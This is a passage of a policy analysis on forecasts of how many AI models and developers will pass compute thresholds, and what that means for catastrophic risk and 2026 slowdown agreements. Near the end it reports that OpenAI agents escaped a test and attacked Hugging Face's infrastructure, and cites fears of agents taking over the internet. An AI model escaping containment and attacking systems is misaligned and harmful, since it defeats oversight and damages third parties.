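2. Set aside the part used for training, which is 40% at first and 30% in later years.
3. Give between 5% and 50% of the training compute to the largest run, and spread the rest over smaller runs in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The largest run gets 20% of the training compute, and the rest goes to eight medium runs and twenty small ones.

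| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| Training compute, at 40% | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Largest run | 8.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Each of 8 medium runs | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Each of 20 small runs | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| New models above 10^25 | 9 | 29 |
| New models above 10^26 | 0 | 9 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 9 | 9 |

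Developers complete 29 runs in both years, but every run in the second year is 4.1 times as large. The small runs therefore pass 10^25 FLOP and the medium ones pass 10^26. The number of models close to the largest run stays the same because the largest run grows by the same factor as the others.

The share of training compute that goes to the largest run is very uncertain. If total training compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a 5% share and 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a 50% share. A larger share also leaves less compute for other runs.

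### Projecting the largest run first

Epoch AI works in the opposite direction. It projects the largest run of each year and then estimates how many other models will be within a given distance of it. The compute of the largest run is

C = (I / P) × S × U × T

where I is the cost of the hardware, P the price per chip including servers and networking, S the chip's top speed, U the share of that speed the chips achieve, and T the length of the run in seconds.

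For the start of 2025, Epoch AI puts the hardware cost at about $3 billion and the length of the training run at 100 days. It prices an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000. At $34,000 each, $3 billion buys about 88,000 chips, which could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI dates the H100 price to mid-2023 and expects price-performance to improve 1.3-fold a year, which raises the result to about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2025. Its estimate for Grok 3 at the time was almost exactly the same.

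In the central projection, training compute continues its historical growth of 4.6-fold a year. Investment grows about threefold a year, and training runs become about 13% longer each year at first. Epoch AI calculated how much investment must have grown to explain the trend in compute, given the trends in chips and duration, rather than fitting the investment trend to spending data. The investment figures are therefore not independent evidence that the compute trend will continue.

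Epoch AI then estimates how many models developers will release. It counts notable models whose training compute it can estimate. Notable models are those that meet criteria such as wide use or state-of-the-art results. Their number has grown 18% a year since 2010, and if that growth continued, there would be 162 new models in 2030.

Epoch AI draws each projected model's size at random, as a share of the largest training run, from the record of 2010 to 2024. In that record, a few models each year were close to the largest run and many were far smaller. Before drawing, Epoch AI adjusts the record to produce a chosen number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run is 10^28 FLOP and the draw is 2%, the model has 2 × 10^26 FLOP and counts as above 10^26.

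This projection counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, count as one model. A regulator that treats every substantially modified version as a separate model would count more models.

### Why the central projections differ

Kumar and Manning give totals for the end of each year and Epoch AI for the start of the next, so the two sets of figures refer to nearly the same dates.

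| Date | Kumar and Manning, models above 10^26 | Epoch AI, models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 7 | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 24 | 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 | 80 |
| Start of 2029 | 81 | – |
| Start of 2030 | – | 235 |

Both series rise by more each year, but their percentage growth slows. As the frontier moves further beyond the 10^26 FLOP threshold, ordinary models start to pass it, not only the largest ones. Once most new models are above the threshold, the count can grow only as fast as developers release models.

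The two projections are fairly close until the start of 2027, but by the start of 2028 Epoch AI's is 70% higher. Faster growth in compute explains less of this gap than the growth rates suggest. In the other projection, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the share used for training falls from 40% to 30% over three years, so training compute grows about 3.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's rate is higher, at 4.6-fold, but the largest cluster in its central projection costs only $200 billion in 2030. By the formula above, that buys about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 450 times as much as in early 2025, which is growth of 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI had lowered the cluster's cost from $300 billion because the original projection needed too much electricity.

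Most of the difference between the two projections comes from models well below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's total rises by 23 during 2027. They expect about 15 of that year's new models to be within a factor of ten of the largest run, which leaves about eight smaller models above the threshold. Epoch AI's total rises by 50, but its trend gives only about eight models near the largest run, so about 42 would be smaller. Epoch AI projects that the number of new models will grow every year, while Kumar and Manning expect the number at a given distance from the frontier to barely change.

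The fifty models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's central projection would be about half of all the notable models it projects for 2027. For 2025, it had extrapolated that only about one in six notable models would pass that threshold. The projection therefore requires training runs of this size to become normal among well-known models within two years.

The two projections also count different sets of models. Kumar and Manning forecast foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses, whether or not they become well known. Epoch AI counts only notable models. This makes little difference at the frontier, where nearly every model is notable, but a large difference at lower levels of compute. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. By 2030, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about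 as far behind the frontier as 10^23 was in 2025, so the full count of models above 10^26 could be several times 235.

### Epoch AI's low and high scenarios

Epoch AI also made a conservative and an aggressive projection by changing three of its assumptions.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
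| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters that were under construction in 2025, but disappointing results discourage them from building much larger ones. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a few years, so they fund many competing developers.

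The hardware budgets differ 33-fold but explain little of the difference between 61 and 528 models. Even a $30 billion cluster in 2030 could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a run, far above the threshold. By then, the count depends more on how many models developers release, which differs by a factor of 4.6, and on how far below the frontier most of them are. Epoch AI found that using the spread of model sizes from 2017 instead of 2010 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

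Investment matters much more for higher thresholds. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one, and 2029 in the conservative one. In 2025 and 2026, the number of models near the frontier matters most, because hardly any other models could pass 10^26 FLOP.

The scenarios differ in plausibility. Epoch AI added up the electricity needed to train all the projected models, assuming that developers used the best chips and ran them all year. The median scenario needs about 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 50 in 2030, when all AI data centers together might have around 100. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts in 2030, about as much as the highest outside forecast of total demand that Epoch AI considered. It also needs up to $13 trillion of hardware, and Epoch AI calls it plausible but unlikely. The conservative scenario has no such physical difficulty,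 but it assumes both low investment and few leading developers, which need not occur together.

### Tests on past data

Epoch AI tested its projection model by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new AI models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. Predictions based only on data up to 2019, before GPT-3, were off by 8.5.

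These errors are modest for a field that changed so much, but the predicted counts were also small. Epoch AI's median projection had about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, so an error of five would be half the total. The test also skipped part of the method. Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute instead of estimating the largest run from investment, chips and duration, so the test cannot show whether the investment figures for 2030 are realistic.

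Kumar and Manning tested their model on the years 2020 to 2023. The data they used to estimate how compute is distributed across models included those years, so this is a weaker test than predicting years outside the data.

Neither test could detect a later change in how developers use their chips. Both projections assume that training compute will be distributed across models roughly as it was in the past, when pre-training took nearly all of it. Epoch AI wrote that it was still unclear how the extra compute reasoning models use to answer would affect the size of training runs.

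Epoch AI also based the scenarios partly on staff judgment. In March 2025, it asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027, and chose projections that roughly passed through their average answers. It set the number of near-frontier models in the aggressive scenario partly to match a July 2024 forecast, in which staff gave, on average, a 10% chance of more than 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

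### Models close to the largest run

Kumar and Manning's forecast is much steadier when the threshold moves with the frontier. From 2025 to 2028, they expect 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run at the time. Over the same period, they expect the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP to rise from almost nothing to 81.

Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier, but it expects their number to grow somewhat. The number has risen 11% a year since 2010, and continuing that trend implies six or seven new models in 2025 and 11 in 2030. The historical trend is weak, however, and a constant three models a year fits the record almost as well. Three is the historical median and the figure used in the conservative scenario.

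The cut-off after Grok 3's release was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 figure for that model, and Grok 4 raised it slightly. Seven models announced in 2025 have compute estimates above the cut-off: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. That is half of what Kumar and Manning expected and in line with Epoch AI's trend. But the count is rough, because Epoch AI's figures for both Claude models are speculative and it has none for other candidates such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true number could well be ten or more.

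The seven models came from four developers. At that ratio, 14 to 16 models a year would come from eight or nine developers, but the ratio could easily change.

### From models to developers

Neither projection forecasts the number of developers. Epoch AI suggests such a forecast as future work because it would show how competitive AI development is likely to become.

Kumar and Manning's method sets an upper limit on how many developers can match the largest run. If that run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two runs of its size can take place that year, and if it takes 5%, at most 20 can. The true number would be lower in either case, because smaller runs also need compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training uses about five times as much compute as the largest run, which would allow at most about five runs of that size.

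No similar limit applies to developers above a fixed threshold, but the models known in mid-2025 give a crude way to convert model counts into developer counts. Twelve developers had trained 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would come from 60 developers. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is unlikely to stay the same. The table shows how much the ratio affects the estimated number of developers across the forecast's 90% interval.

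| Models per developer | Developers if 103 models | Developers if 165 models | Developers if 306 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 37 | 60 | 111 |
| 5 | 21 | 33 | 61 |
| 8 | 13 | 21 | 38 |

The average number of models per developer rose from about 1.3 at the end of 2023 to about 2.2 a year later. In the first half of 2025, the number of models grew by about ten and the number of developers by only one. If the next 132 models also added about one developer for every ten models, 165 models would come from about 25 developers.

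Newcomers could also lower the average number of models per developer. Each of the four companies just below the threshold would enter the count with a single model. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though much of the rest runs cloud services and recommendation systems. If the forecast of 165 models is right, 25 to 60 developers is a reasonable range.

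According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI Act, the safety chapter of the code of practice rests on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers will have duties for models with systemic risk. The website also reports that hundreds of models may soon pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Both could be true, but for 15 providers to produce 165 models, they would have to average 11 each, four times the mid-2025 average. If many of the models come from newcomers, well over 15 providers will have these duties unless the European Commission raises the threshold or exempts some of them.

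### The missing effect of better methods

Both projections leave out algorithmic progress. Epoch AI explains that there is little evidence on how it affects investment, and that it could lead developers to invest less or more. If models stop improving beyond some level of capability, better methods will bring developers to that level sooner, and they will have less reason to pay for larger training runs. If models keep improving, better methods make each new generation more valuable and may attract more investment.

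Better methods can remove the reason for developers behind the frontier to pass a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 without passing 10^25 FLOP, although DeepSeek could almost certainly have trained it for a little longer. A projection based on the historical spread of compute assumes that such developers will keep increasing their training compute as the frontier advances, but some may use better methods and less compute instead.

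The counts also don't account for better methods, so they can miss capable models trained with less compute. Even if the compute needed falls only threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^24 by the end of 2028. A developer could then train a model with that capability and stay below both the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds. Scharre's projection includes better methods, but it estimates the cost of matching a capability, not the number of models that would match it.

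### Comparison with the models known in 2026

At the start of 2026, outsiders could identify three models above 10^26 FLOP, or four counting Claude Opus 4, compared with projections of 7 and 10 for that date. The number of identified models had not changed by autumn 2026. The projections for the start of 2027 are 24 and 30, and Epoch AI's conservative scenario has 10.

The largest training run also appears to be smaller than projected. Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 FLOP about a year after the first above 10^26, which would have been early 2026. In September 2026, it still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

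Missing compute estimates can explain much of this. Epoch AI based its projection on models whose compute it could estimate, and noted that their number had fallen slightly since 2021. Without estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, a count of known models would have stalled even if every projected run had taken place. Delays in data entry cannot explain much of it, because Epoch AI normally adds major models within two weeks of release.

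The inputs that outsiders can still measure have kept pace with the projections. At threefold yearly growth from $3 billion, the largest training cluster would have cost about $19 billion by September 2026. The largest data center that Epoch AI knew of then had cost $35 billion, more than the conservative scenario's figure for 2030. The $35 billion may overstate the cost of a training cluster, since it could include buildings and power equipment, and a company need not use a whole data center for one run. Even so, a lack of investment is clearly not the reason for the missing models.

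One of the estimates behind Kumar and Manning's projection put growth in the world's stock of AI computing power at 2.25-fold a year. Chip supply has also grown slightly faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. These rates are well below 4.1-fold, so total AI compute could have grown that fast only if AI developers also got a larger share of the chips or used them more fully. OpenAI's computing power did grow about fourfold a year.

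The projected runs would easily have fitted on the available hardware. Seventeen new models averaging 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the number needed to bring Kumar and Manning's total from 7 to 24 during 2026, would require about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The five leading American developers could have supplied this with about 7% of a year's computing on the chips they had at the end of 2025.

How developers used the hardware is harder to establish. To reach 24 models by the start of 2027, those five developers would need to have trained about 21 that outsiders have not identified, or about four each over two years. To reach 30, they would need more than five each. They released far more models than that, but many were new versions of an existing base model, which Epoch AI does not count. A few large training runs by Google and Anthropic would have been enough to bring the count to the projected 7 by the start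 of 2026. The projections for the start of 2027 look too high, perhaps by a factor of two, unless Chinese companies or well-funded start-ups also trained several models of this size without disclosing it.

If the projections were too high, the most likely reason is that developers spent their compute on things other than scaling up pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that companies were reportedly getting less than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs, and that GPT-4.5's disappointing reception added to doubts about them. It concludes that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. But GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and experiments and reinforcement learning have taken a growing share of developers' budgets. Neither projection accounted for a flagship model that much smaller than its predecessor.

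The forecast for 10^25 FLOP is easier to believe. For the total to grow from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, it would have to reach roughly 65 to 85 by the end of 2026, but only 36 are known. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The leading developers alone could account for much of the difference, because a run of this size is now small for them and they publish no figures.

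The 2026 models with known training compute are all below 10^25 FLOP, although most of their developers could have afforded a larger training run. Growth in the count may therefore come mainly from companies that were already on the list. Notifications to the European Commission under the AI Act could show whether this is true, at least for models sold in the EU.

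## What theory says about risk as developers multiply

The simplest way to turn a number of developers into a level of risk is to treat each developer as a separate gamble. If each of N developers has a probability p of deploying a dangerous system, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5%, the total risk is 14% with three developers, 46% with twelve and 95% with sixty. Twelve developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and sixty is the top of a rough range for the end of 2028. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. To keep the total at 14% with sixty developers, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.26%.

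### Shared designs, information and rules

Real developers copy each other, so their risks are not independent. Suppose that one of twenty possible designs is dangerous and nobody knows which. Each developer then has a 5% chance of choosing the dangerous one, but the total risk depends on how much their choices overlap:

| Developers | All use the same design | Each chooses at random | Spread over as many designs as possible |
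|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 12 | 5% | 46% | 60% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% | 100% |

If twelve developers all use the same design, they are no more likely to deploy a dangerous system than a single developer using it. But if that design is dangerous, all twelve systems are dangerous at once, which could be much worse than a single failure.

Sharing information can also raise or lower the risk. A developer that publishes the details of an accident helps the others avoid it, while one that publishes a powerful method with a hidden flaw spreads the flaw. Common rules help if they make each developer safer. Reducing each developer's risk from 5% to 1% would cut the total risk from 46% to 11% for twelve developers, and from 95% to 45% for sixty. But if the rules require everyone to use the same safety test, a danger the test misses could get past every developer.

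### How competition affects safety

The formula keeps each developer's risk at 5% however many rivals it has. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition changes that risk. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

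A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The value of e is 0 if the team does not care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

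s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams makes each one less careful because a team that will probably lose has little to gain from making its own victory safe.

If each team knows only its own capability x, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, and a team's safety is s = x / (en − e + 1). If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins. Its safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because the second team then gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. In both cases, s cannot exceed 1. The table applies the model's formulas with e = 0.5.

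| μ | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 12 | 83% | 86% | 85% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 4 | 12 | 33% | 43% | 49% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when μ is high (capability matters a lot relative to risk-taking) and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. The benefit is small and disappears by twelve teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

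In this model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than better-informed teams. Developers in 2026 are closer to the last column, because they can compare benchmark scores soon after each release.

However, the model assumes a single race with one winner. In practice, the lead in AI has changed many times, and a developer in fifth place can also cause harm. Precautions also do not always slow a developer down, and weak ones can cause delays, as OpenAI's pause in frontier training in 2026 showed.

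### The unilateralist's curse

Even without rivalry, a group of well-meaning developers can release too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine N agents who could each take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, but estimates its value with random error. Any agent whose estimate is positive goes ahead.

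Suppose the action's true value is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 87% with twelve. The group errs towards action even though no individual is biased, because the most optimistic member determines whether it acts.

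The result depends on several conditions:

- Any agent can act alone, whatever the others think.
- The action has the same value whoever takes it.
- The agents care about the common good and disagree only about the facts.
- Their errors are independent.
- Each agent relies on its own estimate and makes no allowance for the others' judgment.

Releasing a model's weights fits the first two conditions better than offering the model online, because one release is enough to give everyone access. Real developers also profit from releases, an incentive that the theoretical model leaves out.

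Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy prevented public scrutiny of nuclear policy.

An agent who understands the problem can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting. If good and bad actions are equally common and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. Two agents should each require about 0.54, and four should each require 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents. But the correction requires each developer to know roughly how many others could act, which gets harder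 as their number grows.

Agents can also agree to follow a vote or a law. In 1974, American biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA to discuss the risks, and the moratorium held until a conference produced guidelines in February 1975. National laws are less useful when developers are in many countries, because the government with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

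*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers though most others with access would presumably have objected. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures. The historical record is also a weak guide to releasing a model with a hazardous ability, since a single mistake could be irreversible.

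### Why the number of developers can mislead

Counting developers equally exaggerates the risk if only a few of them can build anything dangerous. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes two American companies as dominant at the frontier. When risks are unequal, the total risk is one minus the product of every developer's chance of causing no harm. If three leaders have a 5% risk each and nine others have 0.5% each, the total is 18%, compared with 46% if all twelve had a 5% risk.

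If the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, the risk from the nine will rise above 0.5% as the access effect eventually brings them to today's leading capabilities. If they are no more careful by then, the total risk rises to 46%. If the danger comes only from the most capable models of the day, the number of developers who pose it may stay small.

The performance effect usually brings a new capability to the leading developers first, so its problems tend to appear there first too. By the time other developers catch up, people may have learned to deal with them. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took the attack as a warning to every frontier developer and feared that a similar group of agents could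 take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

The time available to prepare may be short. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It also warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a state, and such a theft could reduce the lead to almost nothing. Extra time helps most against dangers that have a defense, such as software flaws that companies can repair before models from weaker developers can exploit them.

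Having only a few developers is dangerous in other ways. A company without close competitors could use its models to gain economic or political power, and a mistake by one developer would affect more people. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down, is currently ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would be too expensive for new companies.

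Competition law exists partly to prevent such concentration, so it can also hinder a slowdown. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies made such an agreement.

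### How many parties the 2026 proposals must cover

Bostrom and colleagues describe a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one party can block something good. If an agreement needs everyone's consent and each party independently has a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all join is 86% for three parties, 74% for six, 54% for twelve and 5% for sixty. The main proposals of 2026 assume that only a few parties need to agree.

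Amodei proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access their employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

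Amodei wants regulation for American companies that refuse to take part. The American Conservative quotes him as saying that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He is less confident about China. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement he considers possible. The easiest would be a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, followed by testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The American Conservative complains that he does not mention open-source models, which any number of developers outside the group could build on.

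The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the American government to impose a slowdown so that it doesn't depend on companies agreeing to one. Its example assumes three frontier companies and caps each one's risk of causing a catastrophe at about 1% per month, to keep the total risk near 40%. The simple formula gives about the same total, 42%, over 18 months. With twelve companies at the same monthly risk, the total would be 89%, and keeping it at 40% would require limiting each company to about 0.24% per month.

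The group acknowledges that American rules would not control developers elsewhere. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, partly because Chinese developers would have less to copy. It also thinks the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. It warns that under a voluntary system, one company breaking the agreement could lead everyone to start racing again.

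The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to less. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

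The White House AI accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, holds "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely, but commits only the signatories to the controls. For other companies, it says only that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment.

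Zuckerberg's description is roughly right for the largest known training runs. The six signatories include every American developer known to have passed 10^25 FLOP except Inflection. But six of the thirteen developers above that threshold are foreign companies that did not sign: Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Mistral and Aramco. The four companies just below it, including DeepSeek and Amazon, did not sign either.

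Chinese state media have objected to China being left out of such plans. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily as saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The newspaper considers Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, but supports talks between China and the US on shared risks.

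Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which four countries agree to follow a vote on changing the climate and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for denying the fifth country a vote, but that would not stop it from acting.
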